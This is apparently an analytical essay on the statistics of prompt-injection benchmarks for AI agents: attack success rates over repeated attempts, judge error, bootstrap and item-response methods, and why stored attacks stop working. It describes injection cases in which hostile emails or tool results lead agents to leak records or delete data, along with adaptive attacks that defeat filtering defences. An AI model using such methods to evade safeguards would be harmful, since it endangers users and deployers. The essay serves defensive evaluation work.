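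A tester can estimate how much this help contributes by replaying the same attacks after changing details that an outsider couldn't know, such as the tool names, the user's request, or which search result contains the hostile text. Attacks that depend on the original details would fail. This would measure only part of the help, because the feedback also helped participants find attacks that work regardless of such details. Measuring the rest would require a new group of participants who get less feedback.

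The way ART replays multi-turn conversations may also raise the rate. For attacks that took several turns, the researchers gave the target model the conversation up to the last reply and let it continue, so the earlier replies came from the source model. A robust model may therefore be continuing a conversation in which a weaker model has already partly agreed to do something harmful, which the robust model would have refused at the start. Replay could also lower the rate, because the participant chose each message to suit the source model's answers. Calculating separate rates for single-turn and multi-turn attacks would be a good first check, but it would be better to replay only the attacker's messages and have the target write every reply.

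### Lenient judges and unclear policies

A judge's rare mistakes can explain a high attack success rate at 100 attempts per scenario, but not at ten. For random errors alone to make 95% of scenarios count as broken within ten attempts, the judge would have to mark about 26% of failed attacks as successful.

That seems unlikely in ART. The judge's instructions require it to be extremely strict and to give a lower score when unsure, and they rule out two of the tricks that had fooled the competition's judges. But a model can fail to follow such instructions, and grading errors did turn up later.

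A result near 100% is easy to check by hand. Replaying 4,700 attacks on 19 models produces 89,300 verdicts, but there are only 836 combinations of model and scenario. A scenario counts as broken on a model if one recorded success is real, so a reviewer can stop at the first real success for each combination. If most recorded successes are real, reading somewhat more than 836 transcripts would confirm the rate over the whole pool. Checking the rates at one and ten attempts would take more work, because they depend on how many successes are real.

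Some policies may also be so vague that it is unclear whether an agent violated them. One ART agent writes marketing emails and has instructions not to create spam. The attacker must get it to send an email advertising a particular cryptocurrency to at least ten people. The scenario makes clear that the attacker is a fraudster, but the request the agent receives may look like an ordinary promotion, and whether the email is spam depends partly on whether the recipients agreed to receive it. By contrast, the medical assistant has an explicit rule never to look up any user except the current one, and a program can check whether it broke the rule.

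A tester could find the vague policies by showing reviewers the agent's instructions and the action, without naming the model, and asking whether the action broke a rule. The tester could also send the attacker's request with no attempt to persuade or deceive. If most models comply, the scenario does not measure resistance to attack.

Vague policies can't explain an attack success rate of exactly 100% unless nearly all the policies are vague. If attacks succeed in all 44 scenarios and a reviewer discards five because their policies are vague, the rate for the other 39 is still 100%. The success rate for a single attempt could change considerably, though, especially if the discarded scenarios were the easiest to attack.

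### What a result near 100% supports

The ART result is good evidence that no tested model was safe from the whole pool of attacks in more than a few scenarios. This was useful to a company choosing a model in mid-2025, because it meant the company couldn't safely give an agent access to patient records and rely on the agent's own judgement to protect them, whichever model it chose. The company also needed protection outside the model, such as limits on which records the agent could open.

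A scenario success rate near 100% is compatible with most attacks failing, and about 29 of every 30 attempts in the competition did fail. In its conclusion, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* argues that the near-100% rates go beyond "rare edge cases". This is fair if it means that every kind of scenario had weaknesses, but successful attacks were rare among the attempts.

The result also doesn't measure the risk to a particular company, which depends on how many attackers try, whether their text reaches the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. *We cannot simulate AI security research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for similar reasons that a benchmark ASR is of little use for judging security. The post recommends that vulnerability reports state the exact model and surrounding software, who can trigger the attack, which credentials the agent holds, and which attempts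 failed and why.

Readers also can't rank the models from results near 100%. If a developer reduced the number of attacks that work in each scenario from 50 of the 107 to 5, the model's result would still be near 100%.

| Attacks drawn per scenario | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 39.4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The developer has removed nine tenths of the known weaknesses, and the score at 100 attempts is the same as before.

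### Whether one success is enough

It is reasonable to score such a benchmark by the share of scenarios that eventually break, because an attacker needs only one success and, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns, a single successful exploit can compromise an entire system. It is also reasonable to object that a measure stuck at its maximum can't show progress, and so gives developers no reason to make any.

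The first view is right about a patient attacker with a valuable target. If an attack gets the agent to post the company's passwords on social media, it matters little to the company that the first 50 attempts failed. The improvement makes the model in the table no safer against an attacker who can try the whole pool, so the unchanged score is correct for that attacker.

But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. A company that notices the third strange email can block the sender, and then the success rate at three attempts is closer to the real risk than the rate at 100. The argument is also weaker for scenarios where one success does little harm. ART counts making an agent speak French against its instructions as one broken scenario, the same as making it leak medical records, even though speaking French compromises nothing. A company could instead calculate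 the rate over only those scenarios where one success would be a disaster.

The second view is right about measurement, whatever one thinks of the risk. A score near 100% can correctly show that every model is insecure and still be useless for deciding which of two training methods works better. Both views can hold because they concern different uses of the same data. Publishing the success rate at one attempt alongside the rate at many attempts would serve both uses.

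Gray Swan's researchers use both kinds of number. In his December 2025 talk, Zou cited the rate per chat, not the 100% success rate, just before saying that agents were nowhere near reliable enough. He also said that some recent models were making "incredible progress" on such benchmarks, which a score fixed at 100% could not show.

ART could still separate models at one attempt because some of its attacks worked on more models than others. Most of the attacks worked on a weak model and a minority worked on a strong one, even if each scenario contained an attack that worked on both. The researchers found, for example, that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.

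Part of that difference may come from the choice of attacks. Participants had attacked o3-mini at two reasoning settings but had never attacked o4-mini, so up to ten of the roughly 107 attacks per scenario had already worked on some version of o3-mini. If all ten worked again on o3-mini and none worked on o4-mini, they would account for about nine percentage points of the difference at one attempt. That is small compared with the 40 points between the strongest and weakest models, but it could easily change the order of two models ranked next to each other.

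Developers continued to use ART to rank models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Gray Swan ran it on 23 models at one and ten attempts, and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rates. Opus 4.5, the next Claude model to lead the ranking, withstood all 100 attempts in 37% of scenarios, even though Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had picked attacks that transferred particularly well. The near-100% rates of 2025 therefore depended on the models of the time as well as on the attack pool, and rates had fallen before Anthropic replaced ART. Schneier quotes a rate of 20.8% for GPT-5.5 within 15 attempts on the replacement.

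## Testing whether the benchmark still separates systems

A benchmark still separates two systems if the gap between their scores is bigger than chance would produce and reappears when measured another way. Most checks of this need the verdict on each attempt, which published results seldom include, but several can be done roughly with averages alone.

### Comparing the gap with its uncertainty

The standard error of an attack success rate (ASR) is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar attacks would give. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the standard error is

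√(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 1,130 attacks with an ASR of 5%, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points, so the interval runs from 3.7% to 6.3%.

That interval is too narrow for a benchmark of stored attacks, because attacks in the same scenario share a task, a set of tools and a goal, so their results are not independent. If a model always asks the user before sending money, every attack in a bank transfer scenario fails, and the fortieth failure adds little information beyond the first few. Attacks that reuse a template are not independent either.

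Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec, applies a standard correction called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attacks per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same scenario. Dividing the total number of attacks by the design effect gives the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative. With 40 attacks per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.9, so 1,130 attacks are as informative as about 230 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they are as informative as about 90.

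Adding more attacks to the same scenarios soon adds little precision. At a correlation of 0.1, 28 scenarios can never give more precision than 280 independent attacks, however many attacks they contain. The set that Dziemian and colleagues built has more than twice as many attacks (2,679, in 41 scenarios), but at the same correlation it is equivalent to only about 360 independent ones. A builder who wants finer distinctions between systems should therefore add new scenarios first.

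Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on two popular evaluations of Anthropic models, standard errors that account for grouped questions can be more than three times as large as the naive ones.

Nobody needs to guess the correlation if the result of each attempt is available. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, and here it should draw whole scenarios:

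1. For each model, calculate the ASR at the chosen k in every scenario.
2. Draw as many scenarios as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average each model's rates over the drawn scenarios, using the same draw for all models.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps between two models is the confidence interval for their gap.

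Using the same draw for all models matters because some scenarios are easy to break on every model. Suppose two models differ by an average of 10 points over 28 scenarios. If the gap is similar across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. If one model is far worse in some scenarios and better in others, with a standard deviation of 40 points, the interval runs from about −5 to 25 points, so it is uncertain which model ranks higher.

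Drawing scenarios at random treats them as a sample of the situations people care about, which is the right assumption for a claim that one model resists prompt injection better in general. For the narrower claim that it did better in these 28 scenarios, uncertainty comes only from the choice of attacks and the randomness of the models, so the interval is shorter.

With so few scenarios, even good methods are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that "two standard errors" intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when the questions come in groups. It recommends a Bayesian model that accounts for the grouping. *evalci* (2026) is free software that calculates intervals and paired comparisons from a table of per-item results.

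Akhtar and colleagues compute a saturation index for the five best models. They divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, and define the index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 if the two scores are identical, 0.37 if the gap is one standard error and 0.02 if it is two. They call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation.

The saturation index calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that huge test sets don't dominate. Changing this choice left the benchmarks in roughly the same order, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for judging one against a fixed cutoff.

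### How the choice of k changes the gap

Suppose each attack has an independent 3% chance of working on one system and a 12% chance on another, and a tester makes k attempts in each of 28 scenarios.

| k | ASR at k, first system | ASR at k, second system | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 12.0% | 9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 26.3% | 72.1% | 46 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 36.7% | 85.3% | 49 | 4.3 |
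| 100 | 95.2% | Over 99.9% | 5 | 1.2 |

Both systems are near the floor at k = 1 and near the ceiling at k = 100. The gap between them is widest at about k = 15. The last column shows that a tester with one sequence of attempts per scenario would probably miss the difference at either extreme.

Part of the weakness at k = 1 comes from making only 28 attempts. A tester who replays every stored attack and averages the results gets a much more precise rate at k = 1, but replaying cannot remove the differences between scenarios.

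The best k depends on how robust the systems are. For rates of 0.2% and 0.5%, by the same calculation, the gap is widest at about 300 attempts per scenario. A benchmark with 40 stored attacks per scenario can't provide that many, so two systems this robust will look similar at every k it allows.

A tester who picks k after seeing the results can make a competitor look close or distant. Fixing k in advance or publishing the whole curve prevents this.

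### Whether the ranking holds up

A ranking is easier to trust if it holds under small changes to the test. The simplest check is to leave out one scenario at a time and rank the models again. If two models swap places when one scenario is removed, their order depends on that scenario. A stricter check is to split the scenarios into two random halves many times and compare the rankings from the two halves each time.

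Rerunning the whole set with new random seeds shows how much a model's score varies between runs. *evalci* notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Changing the judge can have a much larger effect. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, used two automated judges to grade the same 12 million outputs from a small Qwen model. One judge counted 4.4% as successful and the other 0.3%. Only 0.12% of the outputs were successful according to both judges, so the looser judge rejected more than half of what the stricter one accepted. The judges therefore differed in more than strictness. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) traces such differences to the criteria for harm, which vary between red-teaming papers.

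Changing the judge doesn't alter the ranking if it scales every model's rate by the same factor. The tester should therefore compare the order of the models under both judges. If a model moves several places, the tester should read the transcripts on which the judges disagree for that model. A swap between neighbouring models is expected when their intervals overlap.

### Attacks that separate nothing

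An attack that succeeds on every system under comparison, or on none, doesn't help a tester determine which is safer. Testers can count such attacks quickly. Suppose they run 1,000 stored attacks on five systems, and 850 fail on every system while 20 succeed on every system. The ranking then depends on the other 130. If 120 of those work only on the weakest system, the order of the other four depends on just ten attacks.

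The number of items that fail to separate systems depends on which systems are compared. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. It removed only 188 of 5,255 items for having no valid answers or the same result for every model, but the models ranged from tiny open ones to large commercial ones. The share would be much higher among five leading models. For a choice between two systems, the useful number is how many attacks work on one and fail on the other.

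### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes how much each test item reveals about each test-taker. For attacks, the most common version gives the probability P that a system resists an attack as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the system's robustness.
- b is the attack's strength, expressed as the robustness at which a system resists it half the time.
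- a is the attack's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of resisting it rises as robustness passes b.

The information that one attack provides about a system's robustness is

a²P(1 − P)

The standard error of the estimated robustness is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the attacks. These are the values for an attack with a = 2 and b = 0:

| Robustness θ | Chance of resisting | Information |
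|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

Because of the floor effect, it takes about 100 such attacks to learn as much about the system in the last row as one attack reveals about the system in the first. An attack that nearly always succeeds is equally uninformative, which is called the ceiling effect.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the formula to choose test questions one at a time, each with a difficulty close to the model's estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way predicted a model's full score on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The method can also save money on a benchmark of attacks, but it can't help test a very robust system if the collection has no attacks that are strong enough. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) similarly found that very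 easy and very hard questions in ordinary benchmarks discriminated least between the models of the time.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to six benchmarks, including one of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people. On that benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that the method can still distinguish models whose ordinary scores are all near the top.

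The difference between models is large at the extremes, where a score of 0.957 means about 43 unsafe responses and a score of 0.999 means one. However, the formula for θ stretches the scale near the top without adding any data, so two models with one and two unsafe responses may get visibly different values of θ because of a single response. A tester should check the standard error of θ before believing such a gap.

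Several other problems are worse for benchmarks of agent attacks than for those in the two studies:

- There are usually too few models. Estimating a and b for 1,130 attacks means estimating 2,260 numbers, perhaps from ten models. Even with up to 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found ordinary fits unstable. When they split the models into halves, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other on one benchmark. Adding prior assumptions raised this to 68%.
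- Attacks that hardly discriminate have unreliable strengths. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the estimate of b involves dividing by a number close to zero, so one such item can dominate an average.
- The formula puts the models in the same order for every attack. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this by letting particular models do unexpectedly well or badly on particular items. Attack data needs some such allowance, since people wrote each attack against a particular model.
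- Robustness may not be a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse harmful requests reliably and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They tested no agents.

Until many more agents have been tested, counting the attacks on which systems differ is probably more reliable than fitting the full model. The formula still helps explain why a benchmark stops separating systems.

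### Pairs that should differ

A tester can also run the benchmark on two systems that other evidence has shown to differ in robustness, such as a model with and without a proven safeguard. If the scores are the same, the benchmark can't detect differences of that size.

Kaur makes a related argument about how much evidence a failed attack provides. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is secure rise ninefold. If another campaign succeeds against 90% of insecure systems and 85% of secure ones, a failure raises the odds only 1.5 times, and five independent failures raise them less than one failure of the first campaign. A tester can't distinguish these campaigns by a high ASR alone, and so needs both secure and insecure reference systems.

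In July 2026, Anthropic published suitable pairs of results for Claude Opus 5 and its other recent models, testing each with and without probes. The probes scan what a tool returns for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The attacks came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts per scenario.

| Test, with extended reasoning | Scenarios broken without probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
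|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a screen | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, operating a screen | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

The coding test detects the effect of the probes on Opus 5, but the screen test has too few scenarios to do so. Even for Opus 4.8, the number of broken scenarios in the screen test rose by one with the probes on, while the share of successful attempts fell from 7.1% to 5.1%. For Opus 5 with extended reasoning off, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with the probes on. Anthropic says this is one more success in 2,800 attempts and indistinguishable from noise.

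The Mythos 5 result is harder to explain. Either the probes don't help that model much in coding, or the test is too noisy to show that they do. A pair is a fair test of the benchmark only if separate evidence shows that the safeguard works for that model.

### Agreement with fresh attacks

The most demanding check is to collect new attacks, preferably in new scenarios, and see whether the systems rank in the same order as on the original attacks. A useful summary is the share of system pairs ranked the same way on both sets, excluding pairs that are too close to rank on either set.

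Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a version of this check in reverse by replaying the LLMail-Inject attacks on models that had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta SecAlign, and 22% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Some of these models had looked almost invulnerable on several other benchmarks. Attacks on SecAlign, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, had succeeded less than 5% of the time on AgentDojo, and attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the agent benchmarks in an earlier comparison.

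A score near zero on those benchmarks was therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attack by email. In the replay, the LLMail-Inject collection still separated these four models, with a spread of 36 points. The tasks and success rules differ between benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show which gives the more realistic rate.

### The July 2026 scores

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for the 28-scenario benchmark that had replaced ART, but gave no confidence intervals. The value for Fable 5 appears in the text of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last column of the table gives the largest possible standard error for each average, which occurs if every scenario either always or never breaks within 15 attempts.

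| Model | ASR at k = 15 | Equivalent in scenarios, of 28 | Largest standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | 5.8 | 7.7 |
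| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 12.3 | 9.4 |

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is worth less than a fifth of one scenario. If each scenario has about 40 attacks and each attack ran once, one more working attack in an otherwise unbroken scenario would add about 1.3 points to a model's score, twice the gap. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two models, between either of them and Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, or between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

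The 18-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol is informative, because even with the largest possible standard errors, its interval runs from about 2 to 34 points. The test conditions are also unlikely to explain the direction of the gap, since Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the public versions of the others may have included some. Terra and Luna are even further from Opus 5.

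Muse Spark is a less certain case, because it scores 11 points worse than Opus 4.8 and the uncertainty on that gap could be as large as about 16 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since success rates vary gradually between scenarios and some scenarios are hard to break on any model. Results for each scenario would show whether the difference is consistent. If Muse Spark did worse in nine scenarios and better in none, chance would produce a result this lopsided, in either direction, only 0.4% of the time. If it did worse in six and better in four, the average gap could still be 11 points, but there would be little reason to think that Opus 4.8 is more robust in general.

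Anthropic presents the fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 as an improvement. At k = 1 the rates are 0.5% and 0.2%, or roughly six and two of the 1,130 attacks. If no attack succeeded against both models, eight attacks distinguish them, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two 29% of the time. If the two attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 also succeeded against Opus 4.8, only four attacks distinguish the models, all in favour of Opus 5, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven 12.5% of the time. Both calculations treat the attacks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

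Reliably detecting a difference between true rates of 0.5% and 0.2% would take about 6,000 independent attacks on each model, by a calculation like those in Kaur's paper. Running the same attacks on both models reduces the number somewhat, but 1,130 attacks grouped into 28 scenarios are far too few.

The saturation index for the five best models is about 0.90 when scenarios are the test items, at the top of the range that Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. Comparing the first model with the tenth instead gives 0.03. These values are rough because, as Akhtar and colleagues warn, scores based on repeated attempts need their own estimate of uncertainty. Still, the values fit the other evidence that the benchmark separated Opus 5 from OpenAI's models but could hardly rank the Claude models.

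Anthropic's other tests show that the Claude models do differ. The last three columns of this table give the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts for coding and screen tasks, or within 10 for browser tasks. The models ran with extended reasoning on and without additional safeguards.

| Model | Stored attacks, ASR at k = 15 | Coding, of 40 | Screen, of 14 | Browser, of 129 |
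|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 | 4 | 71 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 | 7 | 81 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 | 4 | 9 |

Sonnet 5 is last on the stored attacks but first in coding and in the browser. It is nearly tied with Opus 4.8 on the stored attacks, yet in the browser test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in nine times as many scenarios. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are also nearly tied in the first column and far apart in the last. These differences are too large to be noise, so the stored attacks missed differences that matter to anyone who runs these models in a browser.

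The stored attacks may have missed the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because nearly all of them fail on these models, or because resisting attacks in a browser is partly a separate skill. Separate results for the benchmark's coding, screen and tool scenarios would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, Opus 5 did better in all four columns, which is much better evidence of an improvement than the stored attacks provide.

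The browser results also show why attempts should be grouped by scenario. The ASR was 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, or about 48 and 12 successes in 1,290 attempts each. If those attempts were independent, the gap would be almost five standard errors. But the 48 successes came from 11 scenarios and the 12 from 9. Grouping the attempts by scenario cuts the gap to about two and a half standard errors at most, ignoring any overlap between the scenarios where the two models failed. Opus 5 fails more often than Sonnet 5 within the scenarios where it fails at all, but there is little evidence that it fails in more scenarios.

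### What zero successes can rule out

With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's headline suggested that the problem might be solved, but the article explains that this result depends on auto mode.

The bootstrap is no use here, because every sample drawn from 129 failures also contains only failures. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding small artificial counts before resampling when events are rare. For independent cases with no successes at all, there is an exact answer. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

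1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 cases this is 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember. If attacks broke 2% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would find no successful attacks about 7% of the time.

The right number of cases is 129. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, but those attempts share an environment and are not independent, so using 1,290 would give a bound that is too low, at 0.23%. Anthropic also got zero with extended reasoning off, but the scenarios were the same, so this doesn't double the number of cases.

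Attacks also never succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode, and they broke one scenario for Opus 4.8, so this test can't rank the four models in their safest configuration. Kaur calculates that showing an attack success rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 independent cases without a success.

A clean result is stronger evidence if attacks in the same test succeed against a system known to be weaker. Here, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and auto mode stopped nearly all of them. The 2.3% bound applies only to similar scenarios and attacks, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better.

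## What it means when attack success falls towards zero

In mid-2025, the attacks stored in ART could break almost any leading model. By autumn 2026, the best models resisted nearly all the stored attacks that testers replayed on them. Models may have become much more secure, but old attacks can also stop working for reasons that would not protect models against new attacks.

### How the scores fell

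The AgentDojo benchmark relies on a few fixed attack templates. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 58% on GPT-4o with no defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, reports that such attacks no longer worked on the frontier models released around mid-2025.

ART lasted longer, but Anthropic has now retired it because Claude models had been "at or near maximum performance" for several releases, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026. It had already announced the retirement in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. A model near maximum performance could still be broken in some scenarios. In February 2026, 100 stored attacks were enough to break Claude Opus 4.6 in 14.8% of scenarios, or 21.7% with extended reasoning, according to Anthropic's card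 for that model. That is about three of the test's 19 scenarios, or four with extended reasoning.

Some of the fall in ART scores came from changes to the test. In the chart Anthropic published when it launched Opus 4.5, 100 attacks broke the model in 63.0% of scenarios. In the February card, the figure for the same model is 16.5%, so none of that 46.5-point drop is an improvement in security. The February test covers only indirect attacks and uses corrected grading, whereas the launch chart probably included direct attacks.

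Stored IPI Arena attacks still worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some unnamed Claude models, citing Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Six possible explanations

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The model resists prompt injection better in general | Let the same adaptive attacker start afresh on the old model and the new one |
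| The developer trained on the stored attacks | Compare the stored attacks with similar ones that the developer never had |
| People fitted the attacks to older models | Revise the attacks against the new model and see how soon they work again |
| A safeguard outside the model stops the attacks | Run the same attacks with the safeguard switched off |
| The model recognises the test | Put the same attacks into more realistic scenarios |
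| The agent has become less useful | Remove the attacks and count how many tasks the agent still completes |

Several of these can be true of the same model. For example, training on old attacks might produce a model that resists those attacks completely and new ones slightly better than before.

### Whether the attacks have aged

The LLMail-Inject attacks are a good test of how well attacks age because people wrote them against two modest models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them, the attacks still worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign and 22.8% of the time on GPT-5, although both models had attack success rates near zero on older benchmarks. The replay on GPT-4o is less relevant because that model is older than the competition. GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo show how much that benchmark depends on the setup, since Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an attack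 success rate of 20%, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues got 58%.

OpenAI has trained its models to give less weight to instructions in tool results than to the user's. Abdelnabi and colleagues presented the emails to GPT-5 as tool results so that this training could help. More than a fifth of the attacks still worked, so human attacks don't fail just because they are old.

The gap between the replay and the older benchmarks may be partly due to selection. If the replayed attacks had already worked on the models in the competition, they would succeed more often than unselected templates. The replay also counted any unauthorised use of the email tool as a success and ran without the competition's detection defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues call their comparisons between models descriptive, because the models differ in too many ways to say which training method made one safer.

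Old attacks can also help people or models write new ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families and then write 500 new attacks based on them. Without revision, 90 of the 500 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 worked on GPT-5.2. They also had a model rewrite successful emails for other goals. On GPT-4o, the rewritten emails had a success rate of 28% for uploading a file and 45% for deleting calendar entries.

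In the IPI Arena results, by contrast, attacks that people wrote against the weak Qwen3 VL never worked when replayed on Claude Opus 4.5. Whether old attacks still work seems to depend on how much stronger the new model is than the ones they were written for. Attack success will approach zero sooner on a benchmark made mostly from attacks on weak models.

### Filters and broken agents

A developer can bring a static benchmark to the floor without changing the model at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow or Canadian research institutes, put a second language model between the agent and its tools. This filter reads whatever a tool returns, removes anything that looks like an injected instruction, and passes on the rest. These are their results with GPT-4o as the agent:

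| Benchmark | ASR with no defence | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but this isn't true of Agent Security Bench. They blame the benchmark, saying it counts some attacks as successes even though the requested actions look harmless.

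The researchers also found a more serious flaw in Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the set that the agent has chosen to use and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the undefended agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 74% to 9%, even though the agent was no more secure.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the filter in three stages to find out whether it was as good as its scores, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. They began with an existing AgentDojo attack, then tried seven new templates, and finally used a language model that revised its attacks over ten rounds using feedback from the defence. They tested both their own filter and a rival, PromptArmor, this way on one part of AgentDojo.

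| Defence | Existing attack | Added by new templates | Added by adaptive attacker | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 0% | 12.5 points | 17.5 points | 30% |
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64 points | 3.5 points | 75.5% |

PromptArmor's developers had reported an ASR of 0.47% on AgentDojo, almost the same as the filter's zero. Under stronger attacks, the two defenses' ASRs differed by about 45 percentage points. Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the new templates, which were fixed in advance, so a better static test would have caught them. However, the filter's developers designed the new attacks, and another team might have found attacks more favorable to PromptArmor.

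Anthropic's browser tests show how a safeguard can hide differences between models. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, against models running without extended reasoning. With no safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 49.4% of scenarios and Opus 4.6 in 2.8%. With the updated safeguards, the figures were 2.1% and 0.8%. A customer who always uses the safeguards can reasonably care most about the second pair of figures. But if an attacker gets around the safeguards, a customer using Sonnet 4.5 is much more vulnerable than one using Opus 4.6.

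A low ASR can also mean that the agent barely works. On τ-bench, one injection detector reduced the ASR to 0%, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 51.7% without the detector. An agent that can't get through the user's task gives an attacker little to hijack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, alongside the ASR, which would make such cases easy to spot. Their own filter also reduced task completion without attacks on AgentDojo, from 83% to 74%.

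### Training on the same attacks

Developers train their models to resist prompt injection. Google's researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, said they trained Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios with attacks from an automated attacker. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training significantly lowered Gemini's ASR but warned that no model is completely immune. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had received this training, was the easiest of the 13 models to break in the IPI Arena. The training may still have helped, but the Arena included no untrained version for comparison. Even so, Gemini's resistance to Google's own attacks was a poor guide to how it would compare with other models when people attacked it.

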